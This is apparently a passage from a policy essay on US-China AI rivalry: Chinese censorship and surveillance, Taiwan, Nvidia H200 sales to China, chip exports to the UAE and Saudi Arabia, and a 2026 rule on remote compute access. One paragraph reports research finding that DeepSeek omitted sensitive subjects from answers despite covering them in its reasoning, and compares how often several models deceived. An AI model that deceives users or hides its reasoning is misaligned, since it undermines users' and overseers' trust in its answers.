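A less flattering version of the argument starts from the Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power. The party doesn't tolerate rivals, and it would presumably see an uncontrollable superintelligence as one. It also has enough authority over companies to order them to stop. On this view, the party's desire for power makes it dangerous, but would also lead it to quickly shut down a system it couldn't control.

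Some of China's conduct fits this picture and suggests that its government cares about more than winning. It reviews AI models before their public release, has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, and has restricted Chinese companies' purchases of American chips even though the companies need computing power.

But each of these measures has a more ordinary explanation. The reviews help enforce censorship, the rulings may reflect worries about unemployment, and the chip policy protects Chinese manufacturers. None of them shows that the government would give up a powerful system because it might be unsafe. A commenter who had lived in China for almost a decade argued that China gave up nothing by calling for caution while it was behind. A decision to hold back a system that could have put China ahead would be better evidence.

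Chinese developers' published safety work is also less extensive than that of American developers, as Anthropic's figures showed. And the argument that China is the safer choice is difficult to combine with the argument for a counterweight. China looks careful partly because it spends less than the United States. To build a programme strong enough to balance the United States, it would have to give up some of that restraint.

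### Censorship, surveillance and Taiwan

Critics reply that China's government already uses AI to control people. Chinese models avoid politically sensitive subjects, and researchers who audited DeepSeek found that it often covered such subjects in its internal reasoning but left them out of its answer. Some critics also predict that training a model to censor will teach it to deceive in general. Little evidence supports this so far. When researchers compared several open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived least often, in 14.5 per cent of cases, while two OpenAI models did so in 47 and 59 per cent.

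The evidence on surveillance is stronger. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied included some for software that recognises people by their faces or the way they walk, and for tools that recover deleted data from phones. Cheung and Lau found that police were testing the use of DeepSeek to analyse video of faces, vehicles and crowds. Most of these projects were still trials, and officers mainly used the model for simple tasks such as drafting documents. More capable AI could let the police watch many more people without hiring more officers.

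China's position on Taiwan is the clearest objection to the idea that a stronger China would only be defending itself. The State Council Information Office calls reunification essential and refuses to rule out force. In January 2026 a PLA surveillance drone flew for four minutes in the airspace over Pratas, an island Taiwan controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) calls this possibly the first confirmed violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades. Analysts saw this and other recent drone flights as rehearsals for a possible conflict.

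A balance between great powers can be bad for a small country that depends on one of them. If AI helped the PLA find American ships, China still couldn't dominate the United States, but it might be able to keep the US Navy away from Taiwan. Someone who wants a Chinese counterweight has to accept this danger to Taiwan or explain how to avoid it.

The last objection is that a country without open debate discovers its mistakes slowly. A worried engineer in the United States can go to a newspaper or Congress. In China, the engineer would have to report the danger privately to officials, who might not want to pass on bad news. Critics compare this to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which Soviet officials hid what had happened.

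This may exaggerate how much the party suppresses. A former teacher at a Chinese university said that the list of forbidden subjects was short and that AI risk probably wasn't on it. The PLA researchers also published their doubts about DeepSeek while the army was adopting it. But questioning whether a model is reliable enough for a drone is much safer than questioning whether Xi Jinping should have the drone at all. The second kind of criticism matters more if the leadership itself is making the mistake.

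American openness doesn't guarantee a correction either. Americans regularly tell pollsters that they are wary of AI, but Congress has passed little that would make it safer.

Evidence can settle only part of this dispute. Documents and official statements show what China censors, what its army asks for and what it reserves the right to do to Taiwan. Nobody can observe how its leaders, or America's, would behave with overwhelming power, so people rely on their opinion of each regime. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, by a writer who isn't American, asks whether preferring the United States is just a result of having more friends there. The writer would like to think it isn't, but still thinks people should seriously consider what a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be like. People elsewhere don't necessarily prefer the United States, and in a Gallup poll of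 people around the world, more disapproved than approved of each country.

### The same reasoning in Beijing and Washington

The official Chinese argument and the American argument for victory have much the same structure.

| | Seen from Beijing | Seen from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's aim | Absolute military superiority | To match and then overtake American forces |
| The danger of being behind | A technological surprise that China's forces can't answer | An authoritarian state with a decisive lead |
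| The purpose of one's own programme | Defence and deterrence | Defence and deterrence |
| Taiwan | Foreign interference in an internal matter | A threat to a self-governing democracy |

Submarines show how the two arguments reinforce each other. The PLA wants AI to help it find American submarines because it would have to fight them in a war over Taiwan. But some of them carry nuclear missiles, and the United States relies on those staying hidden. American officials could therefore see better detection as preparation for a disarming attack, even if China wanted it only for a regional war. Probasco and colleagues advise the United States to respond by protecting its lead at sea and in space. Judging by their white paper, Chinese officials would probably see that advice as another bid for superiority.

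This resembles Jervis's security dilemma, but the dilemma explains a rivalry best when both sides would be content with the status quo, and China and the United States each doubt that the other would be. Beijing thinks the United States won't settle for equality, and much of what American strategists say supports that belief. Washington thinks China wants to change who governs Taiwan, and Chinese officials say so openly. Reassurance or help from outside might calm a China that was arming only out of fear, but it would do much less to change what China wants in Taiwan, and it could make a war there easier for China to win.

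## Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that China will come to depend on American technology if American companies sell to it, and will build its own if they don't. Any case for selling China American chips has to outweigh the risk that outside help with AI could make a war over Taiwan easier for China to win. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a processor for training and running AI models that is two generations behind the company's newest. Less than a year later Nvidia stopped shipping it. By then about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't let them into the mainland.

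### The argument from dependence

Huang's argument starts with AI developers, who write software for a particular "stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Moving to another stack takes time and money. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* quotes a CNN interview in which he compared the American stack to the dollar and said he wanted it to be the standard everywhere, so that developers in China would also build AI that runs best on American chips. According to AFP, he told journalists in October 2025 that a policy that made America lose "half of the world's AI developers" would do the country more harm than good.

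Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also worries that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will get its customers and could spend the revenue on better chips, then compete with Nvidia abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), he told lawmakers in December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry, though he accepted that national security requires some limits.

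Huang told CNN that China's armed forces would avoid American chips, just as American forces avoid Chinese technology. "They simply can't rely on it," he said, because the supply could be "limited at any time". He added that China already had enough computers of its own to build up its military.

Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends. In 2025 he complained to investors that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American companies.

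### Why a buyer might refuse to depend

Huang's reassurance about the army undermines the rest of his argument. If Chinese generals can see that Washington might cut them off, so can Chinese ministers and company executives. They can buy American chips while they are useful and pay for the development of Chinese ones, so that losing the American supply would do little damage. The risk is easy to foresee, because the United States already cut off China's access to its best chips in 2022.

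Huang could reply that sales could make much of China's AI industry dependent on Nvidia even if the army didn't buy its chips. Competing internet companies may buy the fastest chip on sale and worry about next year's supply later. But the Chinese government can limit what companies import, and it has more reason than they do to plan for a crisis with the United States.

An army can also use American chips without making its weapons depend on further American supplies. It could train a model on American chips and then run it on Chinese ones, so it would still have the model after a later embargo. Tom's Hardware points out that the United States would probably find it hard to disable the chips remotely, and that their owners could disconnect them from outside networks.

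### The terms of sale

Trump's decision followed trade negotiations with China and months of lobbying by Huang. The Commerce Department published its new rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Under the rule it would consider each application for the H200, the comparable MI325X from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and similar processors. Financial Express lists the main conditions:

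- Shipments to China and Macau could be at most half as large as shipments to American customers for use at home.
- The sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The Chinese buyer had to have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening.

The rule also required safeguards to stop blacklisted organisations and military users from using the chips remotely, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were subject to a 25 per cent tariff. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*, citing the New York Times, explains that they had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff.

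Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department defended the rule by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". Selling an older chip was a compromise, since American companies would still have better ones. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) similarly told the Senate in December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

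None of these conditions required the Chinese government to limit its military use of AI or the buyers to test their models for safety. Beijing may have conceded something in the trade talks, but someone who favours the exchange argument would still object that Washington allowed the sales in return for customs revenue.

Chinese buyers had a chance to comment on the terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) recounts what Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told investigators on 2 December. Kessler sent him proposed security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits, and presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies.

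This account is a summary by the committee's Republican majority, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but these conditions were meant to stop the same companies from passing computing power to China's army.

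### What Commerce licensed

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter of that number (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). These records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control law to release them.

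Four of the buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Their licences cover 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total.

| Buyer | Chips licensed by May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, because only Tencent, with 17 per cent of the total, was formally on the Pentagon's list when Commerce issued the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June, according to Eastland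 and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

But the February list shows that the Pentagon already suspected the other three while Commerce was handling applications to supply them. Commerce had a year's warning about Tencent, yet it approved everything the company asked for. It was stricter with Alibaba, which asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000.

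The Pentagon's list doesn't ban exports to the companies on it, and being on it doesn't prove that the army will use a particular chip. Commerce keeps a separate blacklist, the Entity List, of organisations that generally can't get American technology. Commerce defended the licences by citing the security requirements in the January rule. Nvidia told Reuters that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*).

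Commerce seems to have limited the volumes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists no approval for more than 75,000 chips from one supplier. Tencent and ByteDance each reached 150,000 because they got licences for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD.

### How many chips arrived

An export licence doesn't show that the chips were shipped. In the records from 11 May that Mast released, Commerce had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

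The Chinese government was withholding approval to import the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, attributes this to Beijing's worry about depending on American technology. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models.

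ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of H200 chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Many of those went to Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

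By November, only a small part of what Commerce had licensed seemed to be in use on the mainland.

| Stage | Number of chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) | Commerce records, in Inquisitr |
| Licensed by May 2026 | 879,868 (Nvidia and AMD) | Commerce records, in Inquisitr |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people, in CNA |
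| Delivered to companies on the mainland | About 10,000 H200s each for several large companies | One unnamed person, in CNA |

If "several" means five, about 50,000 chips arrived with Beijing's permission, which is 6 per cent of the number licensed. Small quantities also came in through intermediaries.

The Hong Kong figure is less certain than the licensing figures. At least 300,000 of the licensed chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia, so nearly every Nvidia chip licensed by May would have to be in Hong Kong. Nvidia's reported sales also seem too low for that many chips. It reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and much less in the quarter before. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, but one Chinese university paid about $61,500 each for two.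 Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the two people may have been wrong about the number.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. Chinese import limits may have made the business unattractive. Washington had also become more hostile to the sales. A day earlier, the Trump administration had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

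Huang, the loudest supporter of the sales, was also absent at the time. He had resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China, which it denies. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied for him. Since his return, no one has announced that the shipments will restart.

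### Nvidia chips at a military-linked university

Critics of the sales fear that chips will pass from ordinary Chinese companies to the army. Reuters found some evidence in 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The clearest case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 Commerce has refused most licences to supply it.

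In October 2026 the university's management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, from a Chinese reseller. It's hard to see how two chips in a management school would affect the military balance. The university's other contracts are more worrying:

- In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to adapt and train AI models.
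- In April another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for simulations of structures and fluids. Engineers use such simulations to design aircraft and missiles, though also bridges and ships.

Beihang University, which does research for China's armed forces, bought four A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 chip. The United States has since banned exports of the A800 to China.

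These records are poor evidence against the licensed sales in particular. The first licensed H200s reached Chinese companies in August, so the ones the cybersecurity school rented in January must have come from somewhere else, or been in servers outside China. Some of the A100s and A800s may have entered China before the United States banned them. Reuters couldn't tell where the processors came from or where most of the rented servers were. The two chips the university bought in October could as easily have come from smugglers as from a licensed shipment.

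The licensed sales could still make diversion easier because they put more chips inside China. Nvidia's Chinese customers asked it to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to help with H200 sales. Washington approved New Matrix to assemble the chips into computers, according to Attack of the Fanboy. But the New York Times found no clear sign of New Matrix at its listed address, and the firm's owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. When investigators asked Teter about reports that the two firms might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether it mattered if chips changed hands within China. Such transfers matter under the January rule because it allows a sale to Tencent but is supposed to keep the chips from the army.

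Enforcing that distinction would take regular on-site checks. Liza Tobin, who was China director at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told the New York Times she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was checking whether buyers kept to their licences.

The university's contracts show that institutions doing military research will use American chips when they can get them, much as PLA units have asked for systems built on commercial models such as DeepSeek. This doesn't directly refute Huang's claim about the army, because a university isn't the army and nobody has shown that a Chinese weapon depends on an Nvidia chip. A laboratory that loses access to its rented servers can finish the job on Chinese ones, but more slowly.

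Huang may not be the best person to judge what China's army will do. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another summary by the Republican majority, says he told investigators that he wasn't familiar with the military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them. He also said he wasn't aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips.

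### Whether the sales made China dependent

Chinese companies want American chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. CNA reports that no Chinese chip yet matches some of the H200's capabilities, which makes the H200 useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that doesn't need a special licence, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

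So Huang is right that Chinese companies would buy American chips if they could, but the Chinese government was the obstacle. It let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference. A buyer that expects to be cut off behaves this way, taking help where it needs it most and building up its own suppliers everywhere else.

The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, argues that Huang's point that export controls give Huawei a protected home market still holds despite his troubles. But in 2026 Washington was allowing H200 sales to China, and Huawei's protection from foreign competition came mostly from Beijing.

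Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing became so protective because of the American controls of 2022. They're probably partly right, since AFP noted in 2025 that China had expanded its chip industry to get around the restrictions. But Beijing might have favoured its own chipmakers anyway, as it has in many other industries. The H200 episode doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither gives much reason to expect that selling more chips now would make China dependent. If the controls scared Beijing into self-reliance, a licence that Washington can withdraw at any time won't reassure it, and if Beijing wanted self-reliance from the start, cheaper American chips will just make the transition easier.

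The sales also gave the United States little leverage over China, because Beijing is turning away most of the chips itself. A threat to halt shipments may put some pressure on ByteDance or Tencent, which would be hurt more by the loss, but those companies don't decide what China does about Taiwan.

The dependence argument holds in a limited form. Chinese developers who train on Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, which slows the move to Huawei's chips a little. Whether that delay is worth the computing power China gains depends on how much Nvidia's chips narrow the capability gap.

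### What the chips do to the gap

The licensed chips arrived too late to explain how close China already is. Most of the estimates that put Chinese models four to eight months behind come from tests of models released by July 2026, before ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. Smuggled chips, computing time rented abroad, and older chips that China imported legally may have helped with those models.

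Even the small official deliveries could help a single developer. In 2024 DeepSeek trained V3, a model that surprised many American researchers, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are weaker than H200s. A company with 10,000 H200s could train a much larger model, although the best American developers now use far more chips.

Deliveries so far have come nowhere near cutting the American compute advantage to two to one, the outcome Scott Alexander feared, because the Chinese government has kept them small. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong matter more, if the number is right. Nvidia's halt on future shipments doesn't bring them back. If the Chinese government decides that catching up is more important than protecting Huawei, it can let them in, and the US government would struggle to prevent it. The United States has therefore given China some control over how fast the gap closes.

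A bigger supply of chips wouldn't strengthen the PLA straight away, and Chinese companies might use most of the extra compute for chatbots and online shopping. A separate danger, based on the race models, is that a smaller gap between the US and China could leave developers in both countries with less time for safety.

### The hearings in December

By December, even politicians who disagreed about AI in general agreed in opposing H200 sales to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at Huang's public hearing on 3 December. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, made the victory argument, saying that losing the AI race was "not an option" and that the door to China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development, but she opposed the sales just as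 strongly. She didn't want China's army to use American technology against Americans.

In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the hearing he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026) reports that he also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" the company's place in geopolitics.

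His admission doesn't settle the argument about licensed sales. Smugglers profited while the H200 was banned, and supporters of the sales could argue that legal supply would put some of them out of business. But that would happen only if the Chinese government allowed enough legal imports, and buyers on the Entity List would still need smugglers or resellers.

The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Congress is also considering several bills. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales, so a president could no longer decide alone to trade them away. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location.

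Location tracking would help investigators find a chip that had left Singapore for Shanghai. It would do less to stop contracts like the one Northwestern Polytechnical signed, because a Chinese company can rent time on an H200 to a military researcher without moving the chip. To prevent that, inspectors would have to know who was using each server and for what, and neither Chinese companies nor their government is likely to let American officials find out.

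## Supplying AI to the Gulf states and other third countries

American officials can't expect to inspect servers in Shanghai, but they can set conditions for friendly governments that want American chips, such as those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned as the largest outside the United States. G42, a company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is working with Nvidia and other American firms to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster at the centre of the campus. Saudi Arabia works through its own state-backed AI company, Humain.

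### Plans, licences and deliveries

The plans were far larger than the first export licences. Most of the figures in this table come from Hancock (2026), *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main buyer | G42 | Humain |
| Plans | Five-gigawatt campus | 600,000 Nvidia chips, and a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk |
| Licence of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
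| Progress by late 2026 | First chips arrived in May; first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026 | Installation of about 27,000 chips due to start in the last quarter |

Humain expects its 27,000 chips to need up to 84 megawatts, or about three kilowatts each. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, roughly half the power capacity of the first stage in Abu Dhabi and 2 per cent of the whole campus's.

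The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026 without giving a number. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), the American approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards that the two governments jointly oversee.

In July the Commerce Department went much further and moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. UAE government agencies and approved companies no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* notes that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export-control regimes, and that Saudi Arabia isn't in the group.

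G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have this privilege for only 270 days. It lapses on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval and show a good record of compliance.

### "If we don't sell, China will"

Supporters of the deals usually say that if America doesn't supply the Gulf, China will. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that China can't make enough chips to replace the American supply. The estimate that Anthropic cites supports her, since it puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. Beijing is also steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which leaves fewer to export.

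China's Huawei might still supply a country that wanted a few thousand AI chips, but it could not fill a five-gigawatt campus. Huawei tried to sell AI chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

The argument works better for models than for chips. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, whatever the US government decides. But selling a country American chips doesn't keep Chinese models out, because they also run on Nvidia's chips.

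### Whose side the computers are on

A second argument for the deals is that countries hosting American technology will follow American security policy. G42 is the best example. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, the company reportedly promised the US government that it would stop working with China altogether. Al Otaiba says the UAE is "not hedging" between suppliers.

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, but the UAE's government has stayed close to China. Toner pointed out in 2025 that Gulf states held joint military exercises with China and that their rulers had close personal and business ties with Chinese leaders.

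It's also unclear whether the chips made the UAE more loyal or rewarded it for being loyal already. In July, the Commerce Department justified the new privileges partly by citing the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The UAE had already helped the United States against Iran and its allies for decades. But it had also wanted the chips for years, so the hope of getting them may have encouraged it to help.

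The United States has some leverage over the UAE. The argument for making a buyer dependent applies better to the UAE than to China, because the UAE has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei and most of its campus is still empty. The April deadline gives Washington an early chance to use that leverage.

But the UAE has leverage too. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds were discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Trump also has a personal interest. In his financial disclosures he reported $263 million from selling part of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Middle Eastern investors, some from the UAE, had earlier announced plans to put $500 million into it for a 49 per cent stake. These financial ties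 could make an American threat to withhold chips less believable, though they don't prove that the money secured the UAE's access to them.

Supporters also count data centres in the Gulf as extra computing power for the American side. Toner accepts that the trade is a natural one, because America has chips but struggles with building permits and electricity, while the Gulf has land, sun and oil. Some people compare the data centres to American military bases abroad, and she thinks there might be few drawbacks if the United States controlled them to that degree. The comparison weakens as the host country owns or uses more of the chips.

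The July rule lets eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, bring in chips without a licence. It also lets the UAE's own ministries do so. A chip in an Emirati ministry does not add to American capacity the way one in a Microsoft data centre does.

Even chips that Americans control may add little to American strength in wartime if they are in the Gulf, where they are more exposed to attack than at home. During the war with Iran, ServerNews reported that Iranian drones had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and affected another in Bahrain. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

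### What the Gulf's armies and police may do with it

OpenAI described its agreement with the UAE as "rooted in democratic values". Toner objects that the UAE is a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. The country scores about 18 out of 100 on the democracy index of Freedom House, an American research organisation. Some of the companies making these deals have said that computing power will decide how strong a country is. If they are right, selling it to the royal families gives them a great deal of power over their own people.

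Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the UAE's Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces among the agencies that can now receive advanced chips without a licence. The same rule lifted some restrictions on exporting goods for use in missiles, rockets and drones.

Emirati companies also have military customers in mind. They use the term "sovereign AI" for systems that a country runs at home under its own laws, and The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) lists defence among their purposes. One company, Aleria, told reporters in August that its system was already "running national workloads" in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) lists government, finance, health care, energy and telecommunications as the sectors it serves, but not defence. Aleria also sells video analysis tools,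 which a city could use to manage traffic or police could use to follow a dissident.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs Aleria's parent company, became the UAE's national security adviser in 2016, so the security services would probably get access to the system if they wanted it.

All this is evidence of permission, intention and opportunity, but it doesn't show that an Emirati or Saudi unit has used the new American chips to pick a target or identify a protester. A country that has just come under drone attack has an obvious reason to use AI in its air defences, but concluding that it does so is also an inference.

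If the UAE gains a military advantage, its neighbours may want the same. That could start a smaller security dilemma in the Gulf, with the United States supplying some of the competitors.

The effect on safety depends on who uses the chips. If American companies use them to serve customers, the number of developers racing at the frontier stays the same. If G42 or Humain trained its own frontier model, the race would gain a competitor, which makes a disaster more likely in the mathematical models of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan. The Commerce Department approves Emirati companies based on American security and foreign-policy interests, including compliance with export rules, and not on how carefully the companies test their AI for danger.

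Spreading data centres across more countries would also complicate any agreement to limit AI development, because more governments would have to join it and admit inspectors. But the United States could make inspections a condition of supply while these countries still need its chips.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The largest known flow of American computing power to Chinese companies through third countries came from chips they rented in ordinary data centres, many in Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Three gigawatts is 15 times the capacity of the first stage in Abu Dhabi.

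The new American rule on remote access is aimed at this business. Suppose a data-centre company in Japan wants to buy Nvidia chips and rent some of them to Alibaba. The rule works as follows:

1. The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, officials presume that the seller knows about the Chinese customer, unless the seller can clear up the doubt.
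2. The seller works out how much computing power the data centre will provide to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one.
3. If the total is above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's top speed adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic, the seller needs a licence. Officials decide each case individually.
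4. If the data centre takes on Alibaba only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get the licence.
5. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H200s, or 223 of the newer B300s, would exceed the limit. G42 would cross it by renting less than 1 per cent of its 35,000 licensed chips to Chinese companies.

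Some useful computing power would still be available. A company that stayed within the limit could rent just over a third as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, each with about the same top speed. It could train a similar model, but this would take nearly three times as long. It could apparently also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, although splitting one training run between them would be hard.

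The rule has two other gaps. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sellers file reports. A third part makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have a foreign factory make them.

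#### What the rule concedes

By issuing the rule, the US government accepted that controlling shipments wasn't enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says a model trained on rented chips might help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage, among other things. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

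According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security now claims that an older rule always required a licence if Chinese companies were the remote users of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Many of them had understood the rule differently, and the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, in May 2025 the bureau had only called the training of models for Chinese customers abroad a "red flag" for possible military use. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call the new claims "contestable".

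The business was probably large. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress expected no loss in total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If both are right, a lot of computing power that would have served Chinese companies will go to other buyers.

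The rule's effect depends on how officials handle the applications. Commerce approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent asked for, despite a licence requirement. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, so the White House may want stricter decisions than Commerce has made so far. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures but hasn't said what they will be.

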